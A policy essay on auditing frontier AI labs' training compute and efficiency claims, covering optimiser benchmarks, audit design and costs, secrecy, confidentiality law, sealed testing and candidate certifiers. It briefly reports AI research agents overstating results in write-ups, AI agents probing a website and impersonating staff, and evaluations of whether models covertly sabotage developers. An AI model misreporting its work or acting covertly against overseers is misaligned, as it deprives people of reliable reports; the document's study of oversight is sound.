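Academic research gives a good idea of how well efficiency claims hold up, because researchers publish their methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. Most labs use an optimiser called AdamW. The inventors of newer optimisers had typically claimed that theirs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

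Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each optimiser with the same care. For the smaller models, they adjusted one setting at a time, repeating until no change helped. They used the results to predict good settings for the largest models.

None of the newer optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest models the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Poor baselines explained much of the gap between these results and the original claims. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast in a recipe that several of the earlier papers had used, so a new optimiser could appear to double efficiency merely because the old one was poorly tuned.

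The researchers also found that comparing models before the end of training can be misleading, because the optimiser in the lead may later fall behind. The advantage of these optimisers shrank with scale, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew. An auditor therefore can't assume that a gain measured on small models will be at least as large on larger ones.

Careful tests do not always agree. Another team compared optimisers at around the same time as Wen and colleagues and ranked some of them differently. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because the other team processed less text in each training step, which suited different optimisers. Both rankings may be right for the settings tested. Wen and colleagues also report that results from the AlgoPerf competition, which tests optimisers on a variety of tasks, match their finding that certain types of optimiser are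 faster than AdamW.

Claims from AI agents have similar problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, let agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each agent tried many changes and recorded its best result so far. When METR reran the final versions, the gains were smaller, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 they disappeared.

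Training times vary slightly by chance, so anyone who tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will tend to pick a lucky run. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did make significant improvements. Repeating the runs distinguished these improvements from lucky results, and repetition takes little compute when the model being trained finishes in under two minutes.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which AI models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In their write-ups, the models claimed more than their experiments supported. As AI does more of the research inside labs, auditors will increasingly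 have to check results that no human researcher has examined closely, and a well-written internal report is weak evidence that a multiplier is real.

These examples concern people and AI models that had reasons to exaggerate. A regulated lab may instead have reason to understate its multiplier, so an auditor needs protection against errors in both directions. If a high multiplier triggered extra duties or broke a promise to slow down, the lab would want to show the auditor a low one. It could do this by tuning the baseline well and its own method badly, or by handing over last year's method.

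### A feasible audit

The evidence points to a narrow audit that measures how much compute the lab's current pretraining method saves compared with one public method, at the scales tested.

The auditor would start with a training recipe whose code, settings and data anyone can download, and keep it fixed for several years. Every lab would use it as the baseline, which would solve the problem of Lab A and Lab B. When the recipe became outdated, the auditor could introduce a new one and measure the gap between the two, so that figures from different years would remain comparable.

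The lab would then commit to its method by publishing a hash of the code before learning which texts the auditor had chosen for the test. The texts should cover several subjects and be new, so that the lab can't have trained on them. Because the lab could submit a weaker method than the one it used in its real run, the auditor would also need to confirm that the code matches, for example by repeating randomly chosen segments of that run.

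The auditor would test the lab's method and the baseline by training models of about five sizes with each. The auditor would choose the sizes, the amount of data per parameter and the random starting points, and repeat some runs to measure the effect of chance. Both methods would get the same tuning budget. The lab could tune its own method, which it knows best, but an independent team should tune the baseline. Before the auditor trained the largest model, the lab would have to predict that model's loss from the results of the smaller ones. If that prediction failed, nobody should trust a prediction for a model 100 times larger.

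The main cost of an audit is the compute for training the baseline, which needs more compute than the lab's method to reach the same loss. The table gives rough costs for auditing the example lab's claimed threefold gain on its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run. These costs cover five model sizes, each using four times as much compute as the one before, with the total doubled to allow for tuning and repeated runs. The lab's own run cost about $50 million at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

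| Compute for the largest test of the new method | Total audit compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Remaining gap to the lab's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^23 | $0.5 million | 1,000 times |
| 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 | $5 million | 100 times |
| 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million | 10 times |

Closing the gap entirely would require at least one baseline run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would cost about $150 million, three times as much as the run under audit, which seems hard to justify. METR notes that it may take millions of dollars of compute to learn how well a pretraining method performs on frontier models.

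The middle option seems the most sensible for a frontier lab. It costs about a tenth as much as the run and could finish in less than a week on the lab's 20,000 chips, if the runs could share them efficiently. A smaller trial could start with public material. OpenRSI, a project that turns open model development into tests for AI research agents, lists a series of training runs for models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The series takes 18,432 H100-hours, or about $37,000 at the same price. This trial could reveal problems in the procedure, but it would provide little evidence about gains that appear only in much larger models.

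The auditor should report a range instead of a single number. For example, the multiplier might be 2 when the new method uses 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP and 2.5 when it uses 3.6 × 10^23. For the full run, it would be about 3.1 if the same trend continued and 2.5 if it stopped growing. The auditor could then certify a gain of 2.5 at the largest scale tested and give 2.5 to 3.1 as a plausible range for the full run, while noting that the optimiser results show the multiplier could also be lower. The lab's claim of 3 would be consistent with the evidence, but the audit wouldn't have proved it.

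A range may be too wide to show which of two labs is ahead. If Lab A's multiplier over the public method is between 3.5 and 5.5, its effective compute is between 1.26 × 10^26 and 1.98 × 10^26 FLOP. If Lab B's is between 1.6 and 2.4, its effective compute is between 0.96 × 10^26 and 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. Lab A is probably ahead, but the ranges overlap, so a rule that depended on a small lead would cause repeated disputes.

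Nobody seems to have carried out an audit like this at a frontier lab. It would require the lab to let someone run its most valuable methods, and it would cover only pretraining. An auditor could compare reinforcement learning separately, using agreed tasks and an agreed starting model, but no widely accepted public baseline exists for that yet.

### Testing capabilities directly

Since a multiplier takes so much work to measure, it may be better to test what the finished models can do. It wouldn't matter whether a gain came from more chips or better methods, as is the case with the US government's classified cyber tests. Testing also avoids the problem of baselines, because evaluators can run the same tests on rival models.

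Epoch AI already does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. Such a ranking can be a more useful guide to which of two labs is ahead than two multipliers with different baselines, at least once both labs have released their models.

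The tests also have weaknesses. The same issue of the newsletter reports that Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others did not provide enough information for a verdict. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

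The closest thing so far to an outside audit of a lab's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relied largely on model capabilities. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

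However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. The low end would mean almost no acceleration, and the high end well over the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a warning sign. Even with far better access than the public has, METR could conclude that progress had probably sped up but couldn't determine by how much.

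The cause of the acceleration was harder still to establish. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the growth in compute used for research. This matters to a regulator because limiting research compute would slow progress more if that compute drives much of the acceleration. An audit of the company's compute budget could supply one of the numbers needed to settle the disagreement.

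Capability tests are least useful during a pause. A lab that has delayed its next large run has no new frontier model to test, but its researchers can keep improving their methods on small models. A multiplier audit is designed to measure this progress, but it would have to be unusually precise to detect a few weeks of it. The 14% gain estimated earlier for six weeks of research would lower the part of the loss above the floor by only 1.2%. An auditor would struggle to distinguish that from chance or a slightly better-tuned baseline. After a year at the same rate, the gain would be threefold, and an audit at several scales should detect it.

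## What would a lab have to reveal, and can its methods stay secret?

A lab can support a claim about its total training compute with records that would be of little use to anyone who stole them. But the best evidence that a method is three times as efficient is the method itself, so efficiency claims are harder to support without revealing secrets.

### The least an examiner must see

An examiner checking a compute total counted from the hardware needs the chip-hours for each of the model's jobs, the chip type, the number format and the utilisation. The example lab would show about 25 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A rival who obtained these records would learn roughly what the run cost and how well the lab keeps its chips busy, but almost nothing about the model's design or data.

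To check a compute total calculated from the model, the auditor needs the active parameter count and the number of training tokens for each phase. A rival could learn more from these two numbers than from the whole chip log. Together they give the ratio of tokens to parameters, and labs use a lot of compute looking for the best ratio. The example lab, with 15 trillion tokens and 400 billion parameters, used 37.5 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 3.7-fold gain at large scale to a better balance between model size and data. The lab could limit the damage by showing both numbers to the auditor and publishing only the total.

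To check a lab's claim that it had no undeclared run, the examiner needs a list of all the lab's chips and enough information about each large job to know what it was for. The examiner would learn about projects the lab hasn't announced. The database that Dean and Larsen propose would even link each research job to its code and datasets.

Verifying an efficiency multiplier requires the lab to reveal the most. The examiner has to run or inspect the training code, with its settings and data. The examiner also has to see the scaling experiments, which are the runs of different sizes that the lab's curves are based on. If the baseline is the lab's own older method, the examiner needs all of this for both methods.

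| Claim | The least an examiner must see | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total, from the hardware | Chip-hours, chip type, number format, utilisation | Cost of the run and quality of the engineering |
| Compute total, from the model | Active parameters and training tokens in each phase | The balance between model size and data |
| No undeclared run | All chips and the purpose of each large job | The lab's research plans |
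| Efficiency multiplier | Code, settings, data, scaling experiments and baseline | How to get the same gain |

Scaling experiments are valuable even without the code, since they show which ideas still work in large models and which ones a rival can skip. The code is worth far more. At the $25,000 per chip used in the blog post *Compute Multipliers*, a rival with 100,000 chips would have to spend $5 billion on another 200,000 to match a threefold efficiency gain.

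A method is also easier to steal than a model. The 400 billion active parameters alone take up 800 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, and a security team might notice a transfer of that size. But a method can be short enough for an examiner to remember. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code.

### What a published total gives away

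Even a bare compute total can reveal how efficient a lab's methods are when the model's benchmark scores are public. Suppose a rival knows from its own experiments that it would need 10^26 FLOP to match the example model's scores. If the lab publishes its total of 3.6 × 10^25, the rival can calculate that the lab's methods are about 2.8 times as efficient as its own. The rival doesn't learn what those methods are, but it now knows there is a large improvement to look for. If it can also estimate the active parameters, perhaps from the model's price and speed, it can use the standard formula to calculate the number of training tokens.

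In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which labs rarely share, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On the same day, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes both disclosures.

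Within hours, people were revising their estimates. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. He now guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. Under the standard formula, these figures give:

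6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov's new guesses may be wrong too, since he also had to assume a profit margin and a utilisation level. But a rival lab has its own scaling curves and cost data, so it could probably infer more from the same sentence.

Anthropic revealed less than it could have, because it published an upper limit without naming the models below it. Nesov pointed out that its strongest models might have used more. The loss figures are also partly protected. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. This prevents a rival from looking up Claude's loss on its own curve, but it also prevents a regulator from using the figures to rank the two labs.

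A lab can also hide some of the detail by reporting a range. If the example lab said only that its total was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the rival could estimate the efficiency gap only as a factor of somewhere from 1 to 10. The reported range would show that the model is above the European threshold. It would not be enough to verify a promise to stay below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a lab could increase its compute severalfold from one model to the next without leaving the range.

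### The labs' case for secrecy

Labs used to publish more of their research. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, a Semafor reporter writes that the chief executive of a major AI company "looked at me like I was crazy" when asked whether the company would publish papers on its discoveries.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The company offers outside evaluators deep access instead.

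*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the European Commission's consultation on its guidelines, makes a similar distinction. The response, filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, says training compute "could be highly sensitive information". It expects providers to disclose the figure to the AI Office or national authorities, but not to companies that build on their models. It also objects to updating the documentation for every minor version of a model, partly because this could expose sensitive data. It still recommends compute as the most practical measure for now, because providers have to track it anyway.

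This secrecy hurts companies that modify other firms' models, because they can face a far lower threshold under the Commission's rules if they don't know the original model's training compute.

Theft by foreign states is a more serious concern than competition between American labs. Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and a stolen method would let them do more with the chips they have. It would also weaken any agreement to slow AI development, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s using a method three times as efficient could do the work of 30,000.

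These arguments are strong for protecting training methods but much weaker for protecting compute totals. Anthropic's announcement suggests that a lab can disclose at least an upper limit on its compute when it wants to influence policy. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and its disclosure supports that request by showing how many frontier models fall below 10^26.

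### The case for publication

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue in an Our World in Data article that companies should have to publish their models' training compute. Other kinds of transparency, such as reporting security incidents, may need new systems, but labs already have this number. Ritchie adds that labs could publish it by the end of the day.

They want the figure because it would help show how much AI progress comes from more compute and how much from what they call know-how. Chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, so progress that depends on compute could slow down. Better methods don't face the same limits, so if most progress comes from them, governments may have very little time to react.

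The public can't find out how much of a new model's improvement came from better methods without competitors finding out too. Publishing each total a year late would be a reasonable compromise. If methods improve threefold in a year, a year-old figure would reflect techniques the lab has largely replaced, but researchers could still use it to study the long-term trend. Regulators would get the current figure in confidence.

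The law may not help labs much in keeping compute totals secret. LawAI discusses the trade-secret claim that Elon Musk's company xAI made against a California law requiring a high-level summary of training data. It explains that companies can more easily establish a trade secret in a specific recipe than in general information, which reveals less, and that a law restricting trade-secret protection isn't necessarily unconstitutional. By this reasoning, a lab would have a strong claim for its training code and a weaker one for a rounded compute total. However, the case was about data, and no court has to treat compute the same way.

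The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed arms-control agreement between the United States and China, would go much further. As *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it, everyone could see roughly anything that one AI researcher can see, including training code, scaling curves and model designs. Auditing a multiplier would then be fairly easy, since anyone with enough chips could run the old and new methods.

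The plan relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of the published methods. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough, or soon would be. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a hidden project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That isn't very reassuring, because a well-hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that much computation in under ten months.

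### Confidentiality duties

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties also cover the technical documentation that providers hand over under Article 53.

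This should be enough protection for compute totals, parameter counts and token counts. It protects training methods less well, because officials can keep a promise of confidentiality and still lose the files to a hacker. The limit on what officials may request could also cause disputes. A lab could argue, often correctly, that nobody needs its training code to check a FLOP total. But it could hardly refuse to show the code if it wanted credit for an efficiency gain.

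In the United States, the reporting scheme under Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, which has its own confidentiality rule. Anyone who wilfully disclosed protected information faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The president could allow disclosure if secrecy was against the interests of national defence. The prison sentence might deter an official, but the fine is very small compared with the value of a method worth billions.

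California's SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

These rules can't make an examiner forget a method. An auditor could bar its staff from working for a rival lab until a year or two after an audit, when the method would be less valuable. The EU's staff rules already require former officials to report new jobs for two years, and their former institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. A private auditor in California would have more trouble enforcing a ban, because the state voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The auditor might have to pay staff to stay or ask legislators for an exception.

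### Inspection on the lab's premises

An auditor can avoid the risk of storing secrets by examining them at the lab. But *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Looking at the racks can help check an inventory of chips without exposing the lab's methods, but it can't verify a FLOP total or a multiplier.

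Labs have recently started giving some outsiders much more access than that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it also decides what belongs in them.

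OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as offering source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

One of the four, Apollo Research, has published its terms. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

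These teams are assessing safety risks, but similar terms would work well for certifying a compute total. The auditor could examine the logs on a company laptop and publish one number with a margin of error. Readers would have to take much more on trust for an efficiency multiplier. The auditor could announce a 2.5x gain, but fully explaining why the comparison was fair might reveal the method, in which case the lab could redact the explanation.

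Anthropic has already shared a compute estimate with METR while keeping the number out of the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that an AI model would sabotage its developer or others. Anthropic argued in part that its Claude Opus 4 model was not dramatically more capable than an earlier one, and it supported this with an estimate of the increase in effective compute.

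METR considered the redactions appropriate because the details would plausibly help competitors. At METR's suggestion, the public report still mentioned that Anthropic had shared the estimate. The arrangement is sensible, but the estimate and some details about a later model were the only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment of the report's claims, so the public had to rely on METR for the part it most needed to check. METR had asked how Anthropic calculated the increase, which is a much weaker check than rerunning the experiments.

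A reviewer can also notice when a lab is hiding too much. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found five redactions, four of which Anthropic labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR wrote that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

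### Running the test in a sealed environment

Confidential computing, which isolates a program from the owner of the machine, could let an auditor test a method without seeing it. In the arrangement the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes for safety evaluations, the two sides agree on a program that both can read, each supplies a private input, and both learn only the final result. In a multiplier audit, the lab would supply its training code and data, and the auditor would supply the test texts. The program would train models of the agreed sizes and release only their losses.

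The sealed test keeps the method secret from the auditor and the test texts secret from the lab. It could also protect a compute total, for example by counting the parameters in the finished model without releasing the model. But it can check only what the program's designers thought to include.

Fair tuning, for example, is easier to check when the baseline is public, because an independent team can tune it in the open, where anyone can criticise the result. If the lab claims a gain over its own secret method from last year, both methods are inside the sealed environment, and the auditor receives a ratio without knowing whether anyone tuned the old method properly. A poorly tuned baseline can double the apparent gain, as in Wen and colleagues' optimiser tests, so a true gain of 1.5 could appear as 3.

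The lab could also cheat through the code or data it supplies. The code might contain a compressed copy of a partly trained model, which would give the new method a head start. A strict limit on the size of the code would prevent this. The training data might have been written by a larger model whose compute nobody has counted, which is harder to detect. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

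Sealed tests also need a lot of chips. The $5 million audit outlined earlier for the example lab takes 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 110 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The auditor would probably have to use the lab's own cluster.

The security may be good enough for a domestic audit on the lab's premises, where the method stays on machines the lab already has to protect, but not for verification between rival governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing probably can't withstand every attack by a state, and suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks that the technology already works at a limited scale for low-sensitivity computations, but that a scalable system for the most sensitive ones may take a few years of intense effort.

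For now, the best option is probably to combine the sealed test with human inspection. A few examiners would read the code and tuning records at the lab to judge whether the comparison was fair, while the sealed program measured the gain. This would expose the method to the examiners without giving anyone a copy.

### Can regulators and auditors protect the records?

Organisations that check AI labs are already targets, and an auditor holding the training code of several frontier labs would be a more attractive one. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October in which AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, and Epoch AI says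 nobody accessed private data.

Governments have larger security budgets, but they also attract more capable attackers. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of the US commerce secretary, whose department was about to start collecting labs' compute reports. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, but that doesn't show that the AI Office could resist a similar attack.

A regulator can reasonably hold compute totals and the main figures behind them, because a leak would be embarrassing but wouldn't let anyone copy a model. Training code, datasets and scaling experiments should stay at the lab. So should a database like the one Dean and Larsen propose, because a copy elsewhere would give thieves a second place to steal the company's whole research programme. The auditor can take away its own conclusions and a hash of each file, in case of a later dispute.

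## Who could credibly certify the figures?

If the records stay at the lab, everyone else has to rely on whoever examined them. The examiner needs access to the records, the skill to notice gaps, independence from the lab and the ability to keep the lab's secrets. A lab that lies to the examiner should also face consequences, as should an examiner who certifies a false figure. No existing organisation does well on all five counts, and none is known to have certified a frontier lab's training compute or efficiency multiplier.

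The table compares the candidates. Two are government bodies known mainly for testing models: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Candidate | Access to records | Technical skill | Independence from the lab | Secrecy | Consequences of a false figure | Known checks of compute or efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
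| EU AI Office | Can demand them by law | Untested on compute | Strong | Legal duty | Fines for the lab | None made public |
| CAISI | Voluntary | Strong on testing models | Strong, but politically exposed | Federal rules | Knowingly lying to it is a crime | None made public |
| UK AISI | Voluntary | Strong on testing models | Strong | Government rules | Few specific penalties | None made public |
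| Non-profit evaluators | By agreement with the lab | Strong | Disputed | Contract | Mostly damage to reputation | METR has reviewed figures but not certified them |
| Specialist private auditors | By contract | Varies | Weak if the lab pays | Contract | Depends on contract and state law | None known |
| Accounting firms | By contract | Strong on records, weaker on AI | Weak if the lab pays, but regulated in financial audits | Professional duty | Lawsuits and loss of licence | None known |
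| Cloud providers | Already hold billing records | Strong on hardware | Weak if they invest in the lab | Contract | Depends on contract | Bills for customers, but no known certificate |
| International body | Would need a treaty | Would have to recruit | Depends on its members | Hard between rivals | Depends on the treaty | No such body exists |

### METR's work at Anthropic

The nearest precedent is METR's assessment of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It wanted the compute figures in order to explain the acceleration. An auditor certifying them would instead have to trace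 each figure back to logs and invoices and state a margin of error.

Access to unpublished figures let METR correct a misleading impression. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic did, however, think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

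METR had also made an unfavourable finding in May, when it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey, including its sample size (METR, 2026).

However, other people can't repeat METR's checks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered key to its conclusions about the acceleration, saying it could help other developers move faster. When the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

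Much depends on whether people trust METR, and some don't. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' independence rules. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

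METR's critical reviews are decent evidence that these ties haven't made it timid. Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

### Governments

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, since it can demand records and the Commission can fine a lab for misleading answers. But how well fines deter labs depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. For a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If the lab puts its chance of getting caught at one in ten, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which is less than it would cost to rent the chips for the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP example run. The AI Office would have to test some figures, and make it known that it does,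 before labs took the risk seriously.

CAISI can't demand anything from a lab, because the federal framework for frontier developers is voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023, now thinks its evaluators should have worked inside and alongside the labs (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). The small team had neither the funding nor the access to do so. Taylor wants Congress to pay for embedded teams and CAISI to publish some of its tests. The proposal concerns what models can do, but a team inside a lab could also examine compute logs.

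CAISI does have one advantage that would be very easy to use. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even if the agency has no power to demand the statement. If labs agreed to file their compute totals with CAISI, each filing would carry that legal risk, which a blog post for the general public does not.

The UK's AISI also works with labs by agreement. White's letter mentions its work on the safety and security of Anthropic's models, the sort of work the institute is known for.

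A government can be independent of a lab and still want it to beat foreign competitors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the White House accord, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American certificate that American labs had slowed down, and American officials would have just as little reason to believe a Chinese certificate about Chinese labs.

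An international body could solve that problem, but it would need a treaty that gave its inspectors access, and staff whom both sides would allow to see their most valuable secrets. The nearest recent step is a modest agreement between the United States and China, made in September 2026, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Asked about going further, Trump said America was ahead and wondered why he would "want to do anything".

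### Accountants and cloud providers

Checking a compute total counted from the hardware is much like an ordinary audit. The auditor has to reconcile chip-hours with invoices, confirm balances with suppliers and look for assets missing from the books. Accounting firms routinely do this kind of work. They know much less about tokens, number formats or reinforcement learning, but they could hire specialists, as they already hire actuaries to check insurers' estimates.

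Accountants' current AI work doesn't cover training compute. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and an organisation called AIUC recently announced a package that combines SOC 2 examinations, which cover a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This suits a business deciding whether to buy an agent, but it doesn't require anyone to count the FLOP used to train the underlying model.

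Cloud providers can confirm a lab's bills but shouldn't certify its figures, because several of the largest have invested in labs they serve and none can see the chips a customer uses elsewhere.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls on its models, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or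 had promised to.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

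The commitments remain voluntary. As Stan points out, the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing the audits. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and then hear nothing from the auditor for a year.

The auditors' scope does not appear to include compute. The controls they assess concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and break-ins to other systems. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". A lab can add its compute figures to the contract, but an auditor could fulfil the accord without examining scheduler logs.

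The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

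OpenAI says its agreements with four assessors fulfil the accord and that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to samples of its checkpoints and training records. METR would also be well placed to check that run's compute total, if someone asked it to and gave it the cluster logs.

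### State laws

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.

California passed two bills on auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

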